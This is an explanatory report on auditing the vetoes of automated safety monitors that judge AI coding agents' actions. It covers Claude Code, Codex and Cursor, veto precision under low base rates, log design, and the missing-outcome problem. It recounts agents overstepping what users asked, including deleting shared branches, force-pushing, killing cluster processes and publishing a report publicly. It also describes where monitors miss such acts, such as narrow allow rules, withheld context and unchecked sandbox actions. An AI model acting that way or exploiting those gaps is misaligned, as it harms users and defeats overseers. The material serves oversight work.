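# How Humans Should Audit the Vetoes of Automated Safety Monitors

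## What is a safety monitor's veto, and why audit it?

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and editing files, running commands, installing packages and calling outside services, often for hours at a time. Some of its actions can't be undone. The older safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve each risky step, but users soon approve these out of habit. During 2026 the makers of three widely used agents handed much of this approval to a second AI model. In this report, a safety monitor is an automated system that judges an agent's proposed actions before they run and can stop them. A veto is its decision to stop an action, whereas an alert notifies someone but lets the action go ahead. Auditing vetoes means having people review them to determine whether the monitor was right.

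*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, gives an ordinary example of an action the monitor should block. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work on a program's code, and developers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

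The same veto would have been a mistake if the user had named three branches on the server and told the agent to delete them. A veto of an action that the monitor should have allowed is called a false veto. If the monitor had instead treated "clean up" as permission, and the deletion had run and a colleague had lost a week's work, that would have been a missed harm, which is a harmful action that the monitor allowed.

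The command could be identical in all three versions. They differ in what the user authorised, which is where real monitors go wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but mistook something in the conversation for consent. For instance, a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) was taken as consent to force-push, which overwrites the shared history, though the user hadn't mentioned force-pushing.

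A person who refuses a prompt knows they refused it, but a monitor's veto happens in the background. The agent gets a refusal and tries something else, and the user may notice little more than a passing notification. A missed harm is even harder to notice until the damage appears. Unless someone checks, both mistaken vetoes and missed harms can continue for a long time.

### Three monitors in use

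Claude Code's monitor is part of a setting called auto mode, which sorts actions before any model judges them. A fixed allowlist lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, as well as actions permitted by narrow rules the user has added. Edits to files inside the project also go through, because version control lets a developer inspect them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier.

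The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons through it in writing before deciding. In Anthropic's March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic withheld those to prevent a persuasive agent or a hostile web page from getting the classifier to approve an action.

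After a veto in auto mode, the agent keeps working. It receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. After 3 vetoes in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode stops and asks the user.

Much of this has changed since March. In August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and its documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The classifier now runs by default on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. The thresholds of 3 and 20 still apply, but when a run with no user present reaches one, it now continues without the blocked action instead of being terminated. In most sessions, the only reason the agent receives is the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

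The rules changed too. In March, the default rules required the classifier to block pushes straight to a project's main branch. The current rules allow pushes to the default branch, which is usually the main branch. A veto that was correct in March could therefore be a false veto today, so before judging a veto, an auditor needs to know which rules were in force when it was made.

OpenAI's Codex agent works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands but by default cannot reach the network. The monitor, a separate agent that decides in the user's place, reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

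OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, explains how Codex's reviewer works. The reviewer sees more than Claude Code's classifier does: the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the output of its tools, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. After a denial, the agent has to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews, interrupt the turn. The user can override a denial, meaning a person decides to let a vetoed action go ahead, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users waive that kind of denial.

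*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot from inside OpenAI to illustrate how often an automated reviewer checks and vetoes an agent's actions. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran in the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped for the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The team warns that the ratios vary with the setting. The 4 cases where the agent continued don't show that the vetoes were right, since an agent stopped for no good reason will often find another route too.

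Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of those in which the agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of a set of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. The second figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, mostly because the reviewer let through cases it judged not serious enough, often in line with the researchers' own view. To test usability, they compared the reviewer with users on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is a rough measure of false vetoes only if those users read what they were approving.

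These numbers date from April, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4, and may well describe an older monitor than the one people have now. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) reports that on 13 July OpenAI rolled back a faulty change to the reviewer's prompt that had altered its policy and behaviour. At the end of August, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 from Codex for anyone signed in through ChatGPT, according to its release notes (2026). Around the same time, Anthropic mentioned in a footnote to its comparison of the two products that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review.

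The third monitor, also called Auto-review, belongs to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on the allowlist run at once, other calls run in a sandbox if they can, and a classifier judges the rest. Cursor's engineers wanted a small model for the classifier because the agent has to wait for every verdict. The classifier can open files before it decides, which matters for a command like "python script.py", where any danger is inside the script. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation. If the agent still proposes the action, the user gets an approval prompt, as Cursor's *Run Modes* explains. *Run Modes* also acknowledges that the classifier sometimes blocks actions it should allow and allows actions it should block.

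*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from roughly 12 hours of internal sessions, and on synthetic dangerous cases. They published no error rates from those tests.

Cursor's 4% and OpenAI's roughly 1% (7 denials in 720 reviewed actions) are not directly comparable, because each product filters out a different set of safe actions before its monitor reviews the rest. They therefore don't show that Cursor's monitor is four times as strict. As a share of all actions, OpenAI's 7 denials are only 0.07%. Neither company's figure separates correct vetoes from false ones.

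Some stopped actions aren't vetoes. Claude Code denies an action when the server that should check it returns no verdict, even though nothing has judged the action unsafe. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and includes a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Anyone who counts every stopped action as a veto will mix technical failures with errors of judgement.

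### Why most vetoes can be wrong when the monitor is good

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Its recall is the share of harmful actions that it blocks, so a monitor that misses 17% of harmful actions has a recall of 83%. Developers measure both on actions that someone has already labeled as harmful or acceptable.

An auditor starts from the other end, with a pile of vetoes that nobody has sorted. The number that matters there is veto precision, the share of vetoes that were right. To get to it from the other two takes one more quantity, the base rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful:

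precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The fraction of vetoes that are correct is the number of correct vetoes divided by the total number of vetoes, correct and false. When harm is rare, the share of actions that are harmless (1 minus the base rate) is nearly 1, so the false positive rate applies to almost everything the agent does.

People who build intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for break-ins and raise alerts, ran into this long ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of hearing that a detector is accurate and forgetting to ask how rare the thing it detects is.

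In Axelsson's example, a site produces a million log records a day and suffers one or two break-ins, each of which leaves about ten records. Two break-ins would therefore leave about 20 records in the million. A detector that flags all 20, and wrongly flags only one harmless record in a thousand, would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Only about 2% of its alarms would be right, and the site has one security officer to handle them. For even half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 50,000. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate such systems need may be unattainable in some cases.

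The same arithmetic works for a monitor that blocks actions. In March, Anthropic published a false positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. These figures don't include a base rate, so the table below uses assumed base rates to show how much the results depend on them.

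| Harmful actions per 10,000 (assumed) | Right vetoes | False vetoes | Missed harms | Veto precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 17 | 68% |

(That the middle row's precision equals the 17% miss rate is a coincidence.)

The monitor is the same in every row. Its false vetoes stay at about 40 because nearly all actions are acceptable, while its correct vetoes increase with the number of harmful actions. Precision passes one half when roughly one action in 200 is harmful. Precision therefore depends on both the monitor and the setting in which it runs. Two teams could run identical monitors, one with a cautious agent on routine work and the other with an overeager agent on live infrastructure, and find very different shares of false vetoes in their logs. Neither share alone would show that the monitor was faulty.

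The formula also shows that reducing false positives can raise precision more than improving recall. With 10 harmful actions in 10,000, perfect recall would raise precision from 17% to only 20%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 29%. Auto mode uses two stages to address this problem. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. At the same assumed base rate, it would produce about 850 false vetoes and 9 correct ones, a precision of 1%. The reasoning stage removes about 810 of the false vetoes but lets through roughly one more harmful action per 10,000 actions.

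A precision of 17% doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor is bad. A false alarm in Axelsson's setting takes up an officer's limited attention, whereas a false veto, according to Anthropic, usually makes the agent retry only once. 40 retries may be worth it to stop 8 harmful actions. The low precision is a problem for whoever reviews the vetoes afterwards, because at that base rate about five in every six would be false, and the reviewer has to find the correct ones.

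Anthropic has since published better-looking numbers. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt per session. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Separately, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built synthetic attacks on the classifier, whose miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The 17% figure from March is still the closest of the three to an agent's ordinary misbehaviour, because the experimenters in the tester study picked commands that were obviously dangerous, and Apollo designed its attacks to fool the classifier. Anthropic itself warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic.

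### What a veto log leaves out

Suppose an auditor has a complete list of a monitor's vetoes and plenty of time. Two things are still missing.

An auditor can't observe what a vetoed action would have done, because it never ran. A harmful action that runs leaves damage that an investigator can measure. When an intrusion detection system raises an alert, the suspicious activity carries on, so someone can check later whether a thief took anything. Sometimes the effects of a vetoed action are fairly predictable anyway. In one of the incidents that Anthropic described in August, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (a pod is a unit of running software on a shared cluster) and had queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors' worth of training jobs. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude's fallback was to publish the report on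 a public code-sharing site. Nobody can know whether an outsider would have found it there. The old branches are a harder case still. Perhaps the team had merged all of them months before, or perhaps one held the only copy of somebody's unfinished work. An auditor can judge whether the user had authorised the deletion, and can try to find out what was on the branches, but can only guess at the loss.

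The log also omits everything the monitor allowed. In the middle row of the table, the log would hold about 48 entries, and the one or two missed harms would be among the roughly 9,950 actions left out. A careful auditor could work out veto precision from those 48 entries, but not recall, which depends on harmful actions that the log doesn't contain. The auditor also couldn't calculate the false positive rate until someone supplied a count of the acceptable actions. In the extreme case, an empty log could come from a monitor that blocks nothing or from a good monitor whose agent never does anything wrong.

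Adding the monitor's approvals to the log would help, but only with the actions that reached the monitor. Claude Code's classifier never receives most file reads or project edits. Trębacz and colleagues point out that in Codex, an agent hiding its intentions could do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. A record of every review in their snapshot, approvals included, would cover 720 of the 10,000 actions.

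## What should the log record about each veto?

An auditor who reviews a veto three weeks later has to reconstruct a decision that the monitor made in seconds, with partial information and under rules that may have changed since. The auditor can't do that from an entry that gives only a time and the word "denied". The table shows a fuller record for the branch deletion. The details are invented, and so is the monitor, which gives each action a risk score.

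| Field | Example entry | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Session 4471, review 38, first attempt at this action | Is this a new decision or a retry? |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:27 UTC | What else was happening at that moment? |
| Exact proposed action | `git push origin --delete fix-login old-search tmp-audit`, in the billing repository | What would the action have done? |
| Context the monitor saw | The user's six messages and the agent's earlier commands, without their output (saved copy) | Could the monitor have known better? |
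| Outcome | Veto, on judgement | Did the monitor judge the action at all? |
| Matching rule | Destructive git commands, unless the user explicitly asks for them | Which rule needs a second look? |
| Reason | "User asked to clean up old branches but named none on the server" | Did the monitor misread the facts or the rule? |
| Score | 0.81 (the monitor blocks from 0.70) | Was it a close call? |
| Monitor version | Model and prompt, both with version numbers | Does a finding still apply to the monitor in use? |
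| Policy version | Fingerprint of the complete rules, with a saved copy | What was the monitor supposed to block that day? |
| Agent's next step | Looked up the last commit on each branch, then asked the user | What did the veto cost, and did the agent try to get round it? |
| Override and its author | One retry, approved at 14:09 by the developer running the session: "all three merged in March" | Who disagreed, and what did they know? |
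| Chance of selection for review | 1 in 10 (selected) | How many other vetoes does this one stand for? |

The log should record the exact action, meaning the full input to the tool. Claude Code sometimes folds several calls into a summary line such as "Ran 3 shell commands", which is enough for a user but not for an audit. Anthropic provides a hook (a script that Claude Code runs at a set moment) that receives the exact input of a denied call. If the command was "python script.py", the log should also include a copy of the script as it was when the call was denied, because the agent may rewrite the file later.

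The context field should hold the input the monitor received, which can be much less than the whole conversation. Claude Code's classifier treats a repository as private unless its host and name, or something else the classifier can read, indicate otherwise. Suppose the agent looks up a repository's visibility, gets the answer "public", and then pushes a confidential document there. The classifier doesn't receive the output of commands, so it might well allow the push. An auditor with only the full transcript would think the monitor had failed to use clear evidence, whereas the monitor's input would show that its designers had withheld that evidence. These problems need different fixes, so the auditor needs both the transcript and the monitor's input. The record should also include the results of any checks that Codex's reviewer ran itself.

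The logged reason is text that a model wrote. It can be a useful lead, but it doesn't prove how the model reached its verdict. Not every monitor produces a score. For auto mode, the closest equivalent is each stage's answer, logged separately. An auditor looking for missed harms may want to start with actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared, because these were nearly vetoed.

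A single version number won't identify the policy. In Claude Code, the rules for one action can combine Anthropic's defaults, the organisation's managed settings and the developer's personal entries. The classifier also reads the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions to the agent. An organisation that keeps the defaults inherits Anthropic's changes to them with each release, so its rules can change without anyone there editing them. Two colleagues can also be working under different rules at the same time. Claude Code has a command that prints the rules in effect. A log could store that output and the CLAUDE.md each time either one changes.

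The log should name who made each override and use a shared identifier to link it to the related verdicts. Codex's reviewer also checks the retry after an override, so one incident can produce a veto, an override and a second verdict. On the retry, the reviewer also sees a marker of the user's approval. Without the shared identifier, an auditor could mistake a different second verdict for inconsistency.

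### Allowed actions and the odds of review

The log should also record the actions the monitor allowed, so that auditors can find the harms it missed. These entries can be short because actions in one session share a transcript. Each entry needs only the action, the verdict and a pointer to the point the transcript had reached.

Each entry should also record how the action got through. Anthropic warns that a developer's narrow rule in Claude Code, such as one that allows "npm test", can let a destructive argument through before the classifier checks it. If the log shows only "allowed", an auditor will blame the classifier for an action it never checked. (A setting sends nearly every shell command to the classifier instead, but adds a delay each time.) Internally, OpenAI logs approval decisions, tool results, and both allowed and denied network requests, so its security team can see what happened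 before and after a verdict.

People are most likely to leave out the last row of the table, the probability that a veto was selected for review. Reviewers rarely read every veto, and they review some kinds more often than others. Suppose a team reviews all 20 of a month's vetoes for data exfiltration and a random 20 of the 200 others, and finds that 15 of the first group and 4 of the second were correct. The raw count is 19 correct out of 40, or 48%. But each veto sampled from the second group stands for ten, so the better estimate is 55 out of 220, or 25%. An analyst can make that correction only if the log includes the selection probabilities. The system should record them for every veto when it draws the sample, including the vetoes it doesn't select, because nobody will remember them a year later, after the sampling has changed. Weighting can't correct for vetoes that had no chance of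 selection, but logging their probability as zero at least shows which ones the estimate leaves out.

### Blocks without a verdict

According to Anthropic, Claude Code may block an action without a verdict because a safety check separate from auto mode refused the classifier's own request, or because the classifier's response didn't parse. Claude Code leaves these denials out of "Recently denied", the tab where users review and retry vetoes. This has one advantage for an auditor, because the tab then contains only judgements and no technical failures.

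But an auditor who works only from the tab can't tell how often the monitor failed or how much work the failures stopped. The failures also may not be random. If a safety check refuses requests because of their content, the missing verdicts will probably be concentrated in certain kinds of work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, saw a similar pattern when the model providers' own safety checks interrupted coding agents during a benchmark. All 98 affected trials came from 16 of the 89 tasks. A security team could lose hours to blocks that never appear in its list of denials. The session transcript does distinguish the two, showing "Not run" under calls stopped by a failure and "Denied by auto mode classifier" under calls the monitor denied. A team that collects denials through the hook should test whether it fires for both.

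Codex loses different information, because the list from which users choose an action to override holds only the 10 most recent denials in each thread. A thread with 25 denials has lost its first 15, which may include the veto that started the trouble. If an auditor pools these lists, the threads with the most denials will be under-represented, since a thread with 25 denials contributes only 10 and a thread with 2 contributes both. The list wasn't designed as an archive. OpenAI explains that Codex also keeps Auto-review transcripts on the user's machine by default, and these are a fuller source.

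The log would avoid most of this confusion if its outcome field had six fixed values: allowed, vetoed on judgement, no verdict, timeout, stopped by a fixed rule, and refused by the user. Fixed-rule blocks need their own value because Claude Code applies an organisation's outright prohibitions before the classifier runs, so those blocks provide no evidence about the classifier's judgement.

Some systems stop an agent too late for the stop to count as a veto. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service for developers who build on OpenAI's models. It reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, alongside the work instead of before each step. The service can halt a conversation, but the action that raised the concern may already have finished, and the halt doesn't undo it. The log therefore needs separate times for the action, the flag and the stop, plus a check on what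 ran in between. OpenAI warns that even when the alert's "request_paused" field is true, it confirms only that the system registered a block, not that execution stopped. The service also monitors some requests without being able to stop the conversation automatically, and it doesn't monitor requests made through the older Chat Completions interface. When a stop comes too late, auditors can at least examine what the action did.

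### Calls, actions and sessions

Suppose an agent tries to upload a file six times, and the monitor vetoes every attempt. A log could show six vetoed calls, one vetoed action or one affected session. All three counts are correct, but they can lead to very different conclusions about the monitor.

Auditors can't reliably convert a count of denied calls into a count of affected runs, because the ratio varies. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, put a fixed policy check between a simulated bank's AI agent and its payment tool, then replayed attacks from a public contest. Under three policies that allowed some payments, the check denied 187 calls in 172 runs. In 15 of those runs another payment succeeded, so a denial didn't always mean the check had blocked every payment in the run. Under a policy that allowed no payments, and a prompt telling the agent to try anyway, the check denied 9,385 calls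 in 4,960 runs, nearly two per run.

*Permission Denied* has the most detailed figures on this. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, under three levels of restriction. The strictest level allowed network access only to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator privileges. The operating system and a network proxy enforced these limits mechanically, with no monitor judging the actions, so the study can't show how often vetoes are wrong. It shows how agents' reactions to being blocked affect a log. Of 2,051 trials with complete records under the strictest policy, 675 had at least one blocked action.

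| Restriction | Denials | Trials with at least one | Denials per affected trial | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5,250 | 500 | 10.5 | 55 |
| Privilege | 392 | 283 | 1.4 | 60 |
| File system | 158 | 158 | 1.0 | not given |

The network restriction looks 13 times as troublesome as the privilege restriction when measured by denials, less than twice as troublesome by trials, and slightly less troublesome by tasks. The gap comes mostly from repeated attempts. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of the network denials were for a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same trial. One trial reached 171 network denials. The researchers couldn't tell an agent's deliberate retry from an automatic one, because package installers retry failed downloads on their own. Five tasks also accounted for just over half of all denials, while 48 of the 88 tasks with usable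 records had five or fewer each.

Retries distort veto precision in the same way. Suppose a monitor vetoes one action in each of ten sessions. Nine of the vetoes are false, and the agent moves on. The tenth is right, and the agent tries the same upload 11 times and is denied each time. Precision is 55% if every denial counts (11 of 20), but only 10% if each action counts once. If the monitor is instead right about nine of the ten actions, and the agent retries the one it wrongly vetoed until it has been denied 11 times, precision by denial is 45%. Precision by denial therefore depends as much on how often the agent retries as on how accurate the monitor is. Claude Code and Codex limit consecutive denials, which keeps some of these runs short, but in Codex any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count.

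It usually makes sense to judge a monitor per action, with the number of affected sessions listed alongside. The log should still keep every call, because repeated denials can indicate a fault in the policy, and a shared identifier should link attempts at the same action. Matching the text of commands will miss some attempts. Anthropic notes that a rule for commands beginning "git push" misses the same push when an option comes before "push", and a grouping rule based on text would fail in the same way. Grouping by target and effect (this file, to that server) works better, though somebody will have to decide the borderline cases.

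*Permission Denied* also shows how an incomplete log can bias a count. Under the strictest policy, the researchers ran 3,204 trials but counted only the 2,051 with complete records. If a truncated record shows no block, one could still have happened in the missing part. The losses were also uneven across models. Only 213 of the 801 trials with xAI's Grok 4.5 had complete records across all three policy levels. A veto log should therefore mark which sessions it holds in full. Even a complete log won't show when an agent foresaw a block and so never tried the action.

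### Integrity, privacy and retention

A log on the developer's own machine is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the machine, because the developer, or an agent with enough access, could delete it. Claude Code guards against a related danger by ignoring classifier rules stored in a project's settings files, since a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions with it. For similar reasons, it is safer to send log entries immediately to a place where neither the agent nor its user can edit them. Codex can export its events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for sending logs between systems, and OpenAI notes that organisations can collect them in their central security and compliance logs. Numbering the entries makes a deletion show up as a gap, and including a fingerprint of the previous entry in each one makes later edits detectable too.

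Veto logs are unusually sensitive. When a monitor stops an agent from sending a password to an outside server, the exact proposed action may contain the password. The user's messages can include customer data or remarks about colleagues. Replacing each secret with a keyed fingerprint lets an auditor see that the same password appeared in two vetoes without learning what it was. But sometimes the auditor must know what was in a file to judge whether sending it would have been harmful. One compromise is to keep the full context briefly, with access limited to a few people, and keep the redacted record longer. Strict privacy can still limit an audit. For example, the reason field in OpenAI's alerts may be empty, including for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, and OpenAI states that the alerts aren't a complete audit history. Those customers have to keep their own records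 if they want to investigate.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other law, particularly data protection law, can override both duties.

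None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety law already gives equal protection. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

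A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it writes code, so most of the veto logs discussed here would fall outside these duties unless the agent or its monitor is part of a high-risk system. Article 12 also gives little guidance on what to record, since it lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must identify the people who verified a result, which is the closest the article comes to requiring a record of who made an override.

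Technical standards may add more detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft, while a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage. The international standard provides a common information model for logged events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft also covers how to choose which events to log and which of them deployers need. As of October, European Parliament Research had identified only one finished harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

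A log that met all of these requirements could still miss people's part in a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. By that argument, the log should record what a person saw on the screen before approving an override, as well as their name and the time.

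## How can a reviewer tell whether a veto was right?

To judge whether a veto was right, a reviewer can ask whether the written policy required it and whether stopping the action was desirable given what someone could have found out at the time. The written policy is the set of rules or instructions that tell the monitor what to block. The two answers can differ, so the reviewer should record them separately. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

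| | Stopping the action was desirable | Stopping the action was undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy required a block** | The rules forbid deleting branches on the server unless the user asks for it. Told to "clean up", the agent tries to delete a branch that holds a colleague's unfinished work. | The rules forbid every force-push. The user asks for one, on a branch nobody else uses, to remove a password they saved there by mistake. |
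| **The policy did not require a block** | The rules don't mention backups. The agent tries to switch off the nightly backup so that a test will run faster. | The rules allow deletions that the user asks for. The user names three branches to delete, and the monitor blocks the deletion anyway. |

Both vetoes in the right-hand column are false vetoes, but they have different causes. With the three named branches, the monitor misapplied a clear rule. With the force-push, it correctly followed a written policy that was itself at fault. This is a specification error, and a better model wouldn't fix it. The backup veto was right, but a team that checks vetoes only against the rules would count it as a mistake, and might then change the monitor to let agents switch off backups.

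Prescribing software warns doctors when an order looks unsafe, and doctors can usually override the warning. A warning can follow the software's rules even when the doctor is right to override it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 307 overridden alerts from two Saudi hospitals. It found that 246 of the alerts (80%) had followed the software's rules, and that doctors had been right to override 244 (79%). So at least 183 alerts followed the rules and were still rightly overridden. All 40 egg allergy warnings followed the rule, and doctors were right to override 38 of them.

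If those 307 alerts had been vetoes, their precision would have been 80% judged against the rules and 21% judged by whether a block was desirable. The sample left out alerts that doctors had obeyed, and it over-represented rare types, so neither figure describes the hospitals' alerts as a whole. Anyone who reports veto precision should say which standard they used.

The outcome of a single veto is weak evidence of whether it was right. Vetoing a branch deletion can be right even if the branch turns out to be empty, just as a driver can be right to stop at a blind crossing when no car comes. Outcomes matter a great deal over many vetoes, though. If nearly all the deletions that a rule stopped would have been harmless, the rule may not be worth the trouble it causes. Unfortunately, nobody sees what the stopped deletions would have done.

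### The missing outcome

The veto that a reviewer wants to check is also what prevents them from seeing the action's outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In bail decisions, one of their examples, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them, so the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias, a closely related problem in medicine. Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients go on to have the definitive test.

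In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting the problem at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check because no loan was made.

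A team that compares its monitor with a possible replacement is in the same position. The team can look up what happened after actions that ran but that the replacement would block, but it has no outcomes for blocked actions that the replacement would allow. This makes it easier to collect evidence for tightening a monitor than for loosening one.

In *POLAR* (October 2026), Kang, Cho and colleagues faced this problem with their own monitor, which vetoes a customer-service agent's action unless it can find a sequence of steps that would undo it. They tested the monitor with six agent models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, then sorted all 1,745 vetoes by cause. In 910 cases the monitor had found no way to undo the action, and in 833 the action would have had an effect outside the system.

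The log records precise causes for the vetoes, but nobody had labelled the actions as harmful or authorised. Kang and colleagues therefore conclude that the log "cannot establish false-veto rates or prevented harm". In retail, the monitor most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which they point out can be legitimate requests. The log can show that the monitor followed its rules, but a reviewer needs other evidence to tell whether those blocks did any good.

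### Substitutes for the outcome

One substitute is to replay the action in an isolated copy of the system. For the branch deletion, a reviewer could copy the repository as it stood just before the veto, run the command there, and check whether any saved work had existed only on the deleted branches. If none had, the deletion would have lost no saved work.

Replaying a vetoed action in a copy of the system works well for changes to files and code, if someone saved the earlier state. It works badly when the harm depends on the outside world, because a copy can't show who would have read a leaked document. An installation command may fetch a different version of a package when it is replayed three weeks later. The copy must have no working passwords and no route to live systems, or the replay could do the damage that the veto prevented. Even a perfect replay shows only what the action would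 have done, and the reviewer still has to decide whether the user wanted it.

The agent's next action is weaker evidence. If it asked the user and the user agreed at once, the veto probably stopped something the user wanted. If it found another way to proceed, the original action could have been harmful or harmless. Checking whether the agent finished its task doesn't help much either. With one agent model on the airline tasks, the monitor built by Kang and colleagues raised the average task score by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed most of the monitor's rules, so that it blocked almost every change, it raised the score by 0.09. The two results came from separate runs and are too close to rank, but they suggest that a monitor that hardly distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones can look just as good by this measure.

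User overrides look more promising, because the person who overrides a veto often has information the monitor lacked. But people also override good warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% between studies, and from 0% to 95% for warnings about drug interactions. The reasons people give may not show whether an override was right either. In the Saudi hospitals, doctors gave no reason for 38% of their overrides, and about two-thirds of the few typed explanations were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

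Assuming that a veto was right because nobody overrode it would be just as risky. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports on 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Reviewers found only 28 of the alerts clinically relevant. Doctors had not overridden 182, so at least 154 irrelevant alerts went unchallenged.

One advantage of overrides is that the action runs, so people can see what it does. But users choose which vetoes to override, and presumably pick the actions that look safest. Even if those actions turn out to be harmless, the other vetoed actions may not be.

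That leaves expert judgement, where someone who knows the work reads the record and decides whether the veto was right. Some evidence suggests that such judgements correspond to real harm. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed also looked at injuries from drugs, and all five linked overrides that experts had judged inappropriate to more injuries.

A stricter test compares an auditor's judgement with known answers. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, March 2026) does this with an AI auditor. One model decides whether a piece of code has a security flaw, and an auditing model can then overturn that finding. Fang and colleagues call this a veto, but it only changes a finding about code and doesn't block any agent's action. They ran the system on 435 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version, so they knew the right answer every time.

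The auditing model overturned 186 of the 870 findings, nearly always from "vulnerable" to "safe". It was right 105 times (56%) and wrong 81 times, a net gain of 24 correct findings. This accuracy is only modestly better than chance, because by the published error rates, overturning the first model's "vulnerable" findings at random would have been right about 47% of the time. The audit ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, and a newer model or a human expert might do better.

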